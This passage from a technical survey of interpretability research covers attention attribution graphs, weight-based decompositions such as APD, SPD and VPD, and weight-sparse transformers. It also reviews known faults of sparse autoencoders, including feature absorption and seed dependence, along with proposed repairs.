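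Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's answer in July 2025. To decide which earlier tokens to draw on, an attention head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying their activations through a matrix. If latents with activities *a* and *b* and directions **u** and **v** make up the two activations, the score splits into one term for each pair of latents:

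$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The largest terms show which concepts attracted the head's attention. In the Aunt Sally text, the heads that attended to "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle latents from those heads' input at "Sally", Claude stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts.

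The researchers also used the method when they asked Claude whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to recall the colour first and then compare, but found that some heads respond when a colour and an object match and others when they don't. Steering these heads from yellow towards red changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

To do this, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream. Information can pass between two transcoder latents several layers apart through an enormous number of combinations of attention heads, and SAEs at every layer break that route into single steps. The group also tried two alternatives that kept some form of transcoder, but the errors in these accumulated until error terms dominated the graphs. With SAEs, influences through the MLPs are no longer linear, and that linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. Anthropic's work on circuits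 therefore still uses SAEs.

The method still doesn't fully explain why a head attends to one token over the others, since the attention each token gets depends on the scores of all the others. Other groups have tried different approaches. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention itself with sparse units. Together with transcoders, these units recovered the circuit for repeating earlier text in a two-layer model, but that model was too limited to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores without an SAE and measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

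*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further until most of its attention connections have no effect. After this training, about a sixteenth as many token pairs as before accounted for 90% of the influence between two latents. To benefit, a developer would have to accept the altered model.

### Open tools and simpler alternatives

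Outside researchers can now do most of this. The free library *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and runs interventions on models that already have transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) trains new CLTs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that processes both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator with transcoders, and the generator still produced much the same pictures.

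Other work tries to make the graphs less dependent on a researcher's judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups and names latents automatically, usually into 30 to 50 groups per circuit. It then compares the effect of changing a group with the effect of changing the same number of random latents from the same layers. Farrell and colleagues used a similar control in their unlearning study.

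Most comparisons still test one sparse dictionary against another, but Ameisen and colleagues included a simpler baseline, the model's own neurons with weak activity set to zero. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on their measures of reconstruction and interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons. Those measures are internal to the method, like the reconstruction scores that Google DeepMind came to regret relying on. Ameisen and colleagues still expect that graphs of raw neurons would produce plenty of insights too.

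The simplest alternative is to ask the model, and Anthropic's work on arithmetic shows how that can fail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of latents estimated that the sum was near 92 while another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98 but left its rough size intact. When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It gave this explanation after answering, so the example is weaker evidence about a chain of thought that a model writes while still working on a problem.

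## The case for decomposing weights or training sparse models

SAEs and transcoders both describe a model through its activations. Some researchers start instead from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same whatever text the model reads. A group that began at Apollo Research splits the weights of trained models into simple parts. Researchers at OpenAI train new models in which almost every weight is zero, so that a person can follow the few connections that remain.

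### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) argues that a pattern in a network's activations may come from the data alone, because activations depend on both the network and its input. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always give a point on some complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. A dictionary trained on the model's activations may learn pieces of the curve, even though the model doesn't use it.

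An SAE's dictionary can also split a representation into different features from the ones the model uses. For example, a layer might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, while later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because each object then needs only one active latent, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would need two.

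In a third example, ten neurons together approximate *x*², and the rest of the model uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations. Researchers can identify that direction from the weights leading out of the neurons, but not from the activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the stronger claim that the features a model works with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

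Commenters on the post objected that steering already shows whether a model uses a latent. The reply was that a direction merely close to the model's own would also pass that test. Another commenter thought it was useful to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even if an SAE groups them differently. One author answered that this defence would apply equally to raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error, but he agreed that the post contained no conclusive argument.

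The examples are hypothetical and don't show how often SAEs go wrong in this way. The shuffled-weights test by Bricken and colleagues suggests that SAEs do pick up something the network learned in training. Another commenter pointed out that weights are limited too, because nobody can tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe without knowing what it classifies. Researchers who decompose weights still have to run text through the model to find out what each part is for.

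### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which is based on the idea that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. If a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, some part of its weights holds that fact, perhaps across several layers. Removing that part should make no difference on inputs that don't involve the fact.

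APD treats all the weights as one long vector θ and learns a set of components *P*, each as long as θ. Its first loss makes the components add up to the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta,\ \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

For each input *x*, APD then uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the *k* most influential components to get a smaller set of weights κ(*x*), and runs the network again with only those. The second loss measures the difference *D* between the two outputs:

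$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_\theta(x),\ f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

These two losses alone would allow a single component to contain the whole network, which would be useless. The third loss therefore penalises complicated components, using the singular values λ of each component's weight matrices. A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero singular values, and a rank-one matrix can only read one direction and write one direction.

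$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{\text{active } c}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

Here *l* runs over the layers and *m* over the singular values in each.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose true parts they knew. The simplest was a toy model of superposition, which squeezes five features into two dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

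*W* has two rows and five columns, one for each feature, and after training the columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every column has length 1.2 and every entry of *b* is −0.45. If only the first feature is present, *x* = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and *Wx* is the first column. Multiplying *Wx* by *W*ᵀ takes its dot product with each of the five columns, which gives (1.44, 0.44, −1.16, −1.16, 0.44). Adding *b* and applying ReLU leaves (0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0), almost exactly the input.

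If the other four columns are set to zero, the comparison gives (1.44, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the output is again (0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0). If the first column is set to zero instead, the output is zero everywhere. The network needs each column only when that column's feature is present, so its natural parts are five rank-one matrices that add up to *W*, each containing one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, cannot produce all five because it gives at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

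APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. But the components were only about 89% as long as the columns, much as the L1 penalty makes an SAE's values too small. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 93.5% as long as the columns.

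The researchers also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and APD learned a component for each function. When they removed half the components, the output barely changed as long as they kept the component for the current input. Some components contained part of a second function, more often when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers.

APD could not scale much beyond such toy models. Every component takes as much memory as the network itself, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the network's size. The method often found the right parts only after extensive tuning. Researchers have to choose *k*, the number of components in use, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. The gradients can also give a wrong estimate of a component's influence. The five-feature example worked only after the researchers changed how they calculated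 the gradients, and that change did not help elsewhere.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, each of which is the product of a direction **u** to write and a direction **v** to read:

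$$W^l \approx \sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top$$

For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a full component takes a million numbers to specify and a subcomponent only 2,000. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, as there must be in the pentagon example.

SPD also drops the gradients and the fixed *k*. A small extra network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance *g* on the current input, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1. An important subcomponent stays as it is, while an unimportant one shrinks by an arbitrary amount. If *W*′ stands for the weights after this step, the training loss is

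$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\ f(x \mid W)\big) + \beta_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The second term requires the output to stay the same. The layerwise term applies the same requirement with random shrinking in one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. The last term pushes the importance values towards zero, which keeps the extra network from giving everything a high value.

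In the pentagon model with only the first feature present, the correct importance values are 1 for the first column and 0 for the rest. Suppose the random numbers for the other four columns are 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. The comparison then gives (1.44, 0.13, −1.05, −0.12, 0.27), and the output is still (0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0), as it would be for any random numbers between 0 and 1.

Shrinking subcomponents by random amounts is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones together. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so SPD has to treat both as important.

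SPD recovered the known parts of all the toy models that the group had used for APD, without shrinking those parts. It also succeeded on two harder models on which APD had failed. But each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so researchers still have to work out which subcomponents form a mechanism that spans several layers. In the toy models, they already knew which ones belonged together.

### From Apollo Research to Goodfire

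Braun, Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey developed APD at Apollo, where Sharkey was a co-founder and, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, chief strategy officer. A podcast episode from early June 2025, AXRP's *41* (2025), described him as having recently left Apollo. Later that month, the SPD paper listed Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun at Goodfire and noted that Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work at Apollo.

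The Apollo group had said it could either make APD more robust and able to run with less compute, or use the same principles to design networks that are easier to take apart. It planned to improve APD first, and hoped that a better version would help people detect abnormal processing inside a model and edit or remove particular mechanisms.

Goodfire took up weight decomposition while continuing to work on SAEs. It had already released open SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025, and it later built the detector for Rakuten. The group at Goodfire plans to decompose larger language models, as well as image and biology models.

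### Decomposing a language model

In November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended SPD to small transformers. It also describes L3D, a related method for finding a few directions in weight space that account for each example's gradients. The largest step came in April 2026, when *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, decomposed all of a language model except the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 2 9B.

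Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) makes two main changes to SPD. One is to add a search for damaging combinations of changes to the unimportant subcomponents, because SPD shrinks these subcomponents at random and seldom finds the most damaging combination. VPD adjusts them step by step to change the output as much as possible, then trains the decomposition to reduce that effect.

VPD also penalises subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. Let *N* be a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text. Leaving aside a constant, the added penalty is

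$$N \log_2(1 + N)$$

In VPD, a subcomponent that matters fully on six tokens adds a penalty of 6 × log₂ 7, or about 16.8. Two subcomponents that each matter fully on three tokens add a total of 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12, so the penalty favors using a separate subcomponent for each of the two jobs.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, of which about 205 mattered on an average token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition in place. The last column gives the share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 scored 10% on this measure.

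| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 10% figure for GPT-4 came from replacing a single layer, while VPD covers every layer. But the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is only a rough one.

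A stronger search finds groups of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that together ruin the output. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the output differs from the original, is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but not perfectly so, because a strong enough search can always exploit small amounts of interference between parts. They don't know how much robustness is enough. Robustness matters because they hope to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model, which works only if adding the parts needed for one prompt doesn't disturb another.

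The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD predicted text better with the same number of active parts. This is partly because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer separately. When the training objectives were matched, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although transcoders, unlike VPD, did badly whenever the test differed from their training objective. Once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, a language model judged the subcomponents about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

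VPD's clearest advantage was that it did not split concepts as its dictionary grew. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their available latents. A transcoder can lower its loss by adding a narrow latent for each special case, but VPD can't, because subcomponents for other cases stay partly on and would distort the output.

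VPD also applies to attention, which transcoders leave out. One attention head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads at once. When they removed the pair's contribution, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens stopped doing so. Someone studying the heads one at a time would have missed this common source.

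The group's graphs of subcomponents show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not what calculation connects them. Nobody could compute the model's answer from such a graph alone, so the explanation is incomplete even for this small model.

### Training models with few weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach like the one Apollo's researchers had left for later. Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the SAE for GPT-4, and his colleagues trained small transformers on Python code instead of taking an ordinary model apart. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

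The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm deleted as much of the model as it could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, and the researchers counted the connections in the circuit that remained. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit ruined performance on the task, so the model did depend on it.

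The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value forward, which the model uses to predict the matching mark.

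A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If so, the average should fall in a very long list, and the model should close too few brackets. When the researchers tested this, the full model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction is better evidence of understanding than circuit size, because the test could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

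These three circuits are the best cases, since the group chose them to study by hand because they looked simple. Each took about a day of work. The part of the bracket circuit that the group explained is small, but its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. The group doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

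*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since examined the surviving weights one by one. It reports that a substantial fraction have a recognisable role, which is not true of ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making the models wider improved both ability and interpretability, but the group could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They expect better software and training methods to make sparse models more efficient, but not as efficient as ordinary ones.

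### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

A sparse model's circuits explain the ordinary model people use only if the two models work alike. Gao and colleagues tried to ensure this by training a sparse model with "bridges" to an ordinary model that was already trained. At each layer, an encoder turns the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder turns them back. During training, the researchers also ran computations that start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, and trained the output to match the ordinary model's. They note that each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

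They tested the bridges with two edits to four-layer models. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. They also edited a channel that is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as those starting with "while". This made the ordinary model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

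The researchers call these results preliminary. The results show that an edit to the sparse model can have the intended effect on the ordinary one, but not that both models reach their answers by the same steps. A good steering vector could also produce the intended effect.

Gao and colleagues suggest two uses for the method. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, in the hope that larger ordinary models contain the same types of circuit. The other is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception or refusals, so that researchers don't have to explain everything the large model does.

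### Tests against simpler methods

Neither approach has clearly beaten a simple baseline on a task that people outside interpretability care about. Parameter decomposition has come closest, in an editing experiment. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that matters when the model is about to complete an emoticon, for instance after a colon. They changed its output direction so that the model would continue with the letter "o", and compared this edit, which required no further training, with LoRA fine-tuning.

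With 947 training examples, LoRA made "o" as likely as the manual edit did, while disturbing both the surrounding tokens and unrelated text less. With only 10 examples, it still disturbed the surrounding tokens less, but it disturbed unrelated text more. The researchers had picked a behaviour that seemed to depend on very few subcomponents, which favoured their method. They had also used the subcomponent to collect LoRA's training examples, though a search for emoticons might have worked as well.

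They reply that the edit was the first technique they tried, and that the direction they added passes through another layer, where it may cause side effects that a better choice would avoid. They see promise when good training data is hard to get. Researchers had hoped SAE probes would have the same advantage, but did not find it on the 113 datasets.

Nobody has reported a comparison of weight-sparse models with probes, prompting or fine-tuning. The bracket failure is a practical finding because it also affects ordinary models, but the researchers did not check whether testing long lists would have revealed it. Sparse models could hardly compete as products. Gao and colleagues want to use them to study how transformers compute, and the practical value would have to come from what carries over to larger models.

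The main argument for waiting is that the methods are young. In 2025, Braun and colleagues prioritized conceptual progress over efficiency and said that APD suited only toy models. A language model with 67 million parameters is also too weak for most of the tests that SAEs failed. For example, it can't follow instructions, so testing jailbreak detection on it would mean little.

That is a fair reason not to expect a detector or a safety monitor yet, but the emoticon experiment shows that small models allow fair comparisons on small tasks. Most of the other evidence for VPD is about reconstruction, sparsity and how coherent the parts look, and similar measures encouraged researchers about SAEs. The search for damaging combinations is a harder test than researchers gave SAEs at the same stage, and VPD passes only when the search is short.

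## Whether the faults of sparse autoencoders can be fixed

Researchers who still work on SAEs expect better dictionaries, while Smith and colleagues doubted that anyone could resolve all the faults. They disagree partly about where the faults come from. If the correct dictionary has a lower loss than the one an SAE learned, training failed to find it, and better training could help. If the wrong dictionary has the lower loss, better training will only produce the fault more reliably, and researchers need a different loss.

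Some problems lie outside the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, improved steering by relabelling latents without retraining anything. The faults discussed below are in the latents.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a fault they call feature absorption. It comes from the loss and arises when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a model that represents "short" should also represent "starts with S". Ideally, the dictionary would have a latent for each, and both would fire on "short". But an SAE can lower its loss by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the general latent off for that word.

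Their proof takes only a few lines. Let **s** and **h** be perpendicular directions of length 1, for "starts with S" and "short". The activation is **s** for any other word starting with S and **s** + **h** for "short". A number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | **s** − δ**h** | **s** |
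| "Short" | **h** | **h** + δ**s** |

On "short", the general latent has the value (**s** − δ**h**) · (**s** + **h**) = 1 − δ, and the specific latent has the value 1. The decoder computes (1 − δ)**s** + (**h** + δ**s**) = **s** + **h**, which is the original input for any δ. Reconstruction error therefore does not penalize absorption.

The L1 penalty gives it a reason to absorb, because the two values add up to 2 − δ. Suppose that 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other words starting with S. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

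$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.20$$

This is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with complete absorption. (The calculation lets the decoder direction for "short" grow longer than 1, which SAE training usually forbids. With a fixed length, the latent's value has to rise to about 1.41 and the penalty is about 0.27, still less than 0.30.)

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a small SAE on artificial data with the same frequencies. The SAE recovered four features perfectly when they appeared independently. When a specific feature appeared only alongside a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Partial absorption occurred even when only 95% of the specific feature's appearances coincided with the general one. The general latent still fired on those inputs, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

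The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead, about five times as strongly as the general latent normally does. Its direction is only a fifth as similar to a linear probe for the letter S as the general latent's direction is, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" as the general latent normally would.

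The researchers then checked that the model uses this contribution. When they asked it for the first letter of "short", switching off the specific latent affected the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off made no significant difference.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and SAEs trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes over.

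Changing an SAE's settings doesn't solve the problem. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, while SAEs with many active latents tended to have latents that fired on words with the wrong first letter. This trade-off may matter less for steering, where Jørgensen and Hansen found usable latents in both sparser and less sparse SAEs, but it matters a lot for monitoring, because someone who reads the examples on which a latent fires can't see the cases it misses.

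### Larger dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes to test whether a large enough SAE would find all of a model's true features, as researchers had once hoped. Canonical units would form a unique and complete list, and none of them could be divided further. Nanda and Sharkey both worked on the paper before Nanda turned to pragmatic interpretability and Sharkey to decomposing weights.

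The group trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents each on GPT-2 small, then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A moved latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something the smaller SAE already had.

The smallest SAE missed some concepts entirely and represented others coarsely. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these latents fires on "make sure". On text where it was active, the smallest SAE's error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, about twice the increase in the second-smallest SAE's error.

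Many of the remaining latents were finer versions of latents in the smaller SAE, a pattern called feature splitting. Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, and anyone who wants both can add them together. Leask and colleagues also found latents that each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had merged them. The sparsity penalty encourages merging for the same reason it favours one latent for "blue square" over separate ones for the colour and the shape.

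To take merged latents apart, the group trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the larger SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

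This shows that many latents have meaningful parts, but not that the parts fully account for them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A model also has to store facts about Einstein that aren't true of other famous German scientists, so it may well need a representation specific to him. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and use whichever suits the task.

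### Different random seeds

Even two SAEs of the same size may learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity of the pairs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

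Only 42% of the latents were shared between the SAEs, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another run would find.

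Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported similar results from training runs with two different seeds, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier measurements on GPT-2 in which over 90% of latents were shared. Those SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with the newer TopK design, so TopK, which fixed one defect of the L1 penalty, seems to have made the latents less reproducible.

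Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the loss function's many local minima, where training can stop. That would make it partly a training problem, and longer training did increase the overlap between features learned from different seeds. But the overlap fell as dictionaries grew, so using larger dictionaries makes the problem worse.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent training run, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE designs. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Removing an unstable latent had little effect, and most unstable latents responded to rare surface details of the text.

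They also found that unstable latents can reflect real structure. If a model represents a property with a plane instead of a single direction, any two perpendicular directions in the plane describe it equally well, so two SAEs may learn different pairs. Their latents won't match, but both pairs span the same plane. In tests on artificial data whose true features were planes or larger subspaces, SAEs recovered those subspaces but not the same latents each time.

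This answers the worry that most of an SAE is noise, but it doesn't justify labelling latents one at a time, because the SAE determines which direction in the plane gets a label. A small average effect also gives limited reassurance to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

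### Tests with random parts

To tell whether a repair has worked, researchers need a metric that gives bad SAEs low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed that automated interpretability scores, which are commonly used, fail this requirement. The scores don't separate the SAE latents of a trained transformer from those of a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers originally wrote in the paper's title that SAEs "can interpret" random transformers, but later changed it to describe the failure of the metrics.

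The finding seems to conflict with the shuffled-weights test by Bricken and colleagues, but latents for single tokens made sense even in that test. A random transformer's activations still carry some information about the input token, and a latent for one token is very easy to label, which may be enough to produce a good average score.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs in two further ways. In the first, the researchers created 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so each SAE had the right settings to find every feature. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction was close enough to it.

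When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

An SAE can miss so much and still reconstruct well because some features in the test appeared far more often than others. Their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of appearances. An SAE that learns those and approximates the rest will get a fairly good reconstruction score, even if it has no latent for any rare concept.

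When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The two designs are similar, but TopK fixes the number of active latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Such a large effect from a small design change is encouraging for anyone hoping to repair SAEs, but TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations.

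For the second test, the researchers trained SAEs on real models but held part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They scored these SAEs partly with tests from SAEBench. One of these measures how well a latent identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or a text's language. Another measures whether editing latents can change one fact in the model's output without changing related ones. For example, replacing some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should change the country given for Paris to Japan but leave its language as French.

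The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For the two classification tests, guessing gives 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
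| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. The researchers conclude that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. It is based on the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-latent classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

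The strongest baseline also isn't very random, because its latents could still learn a lot. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, but this allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, when the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which lowers that maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. The researchers present their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and explicitly say it is not a verdict against SAEs.

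### Repairs

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nanda and two colleagues proposed in 2025. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because it contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two groups must reconstruct it together, and so on. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from every stage.

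The "short" example shows why this should reduce absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the one for "short" is in the second. With absorption, the first group rebuilds only (1 − δ)**s** on "short", which adds δ² to its squared error. Absorption still saves λδ in sparsity penalty. Since 5% of inputs are "short", the average loss changes by

$$0.05\,(\delta^2 - \lambda\delta)$$

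The loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best solution has δ = 0.1, so the general latent fires at 0.9 on "short". In an ordinary SAE, δ would go to 1 and the general latent would not fire. In practice, the result depends on whether the general concepts end up in the early groups.

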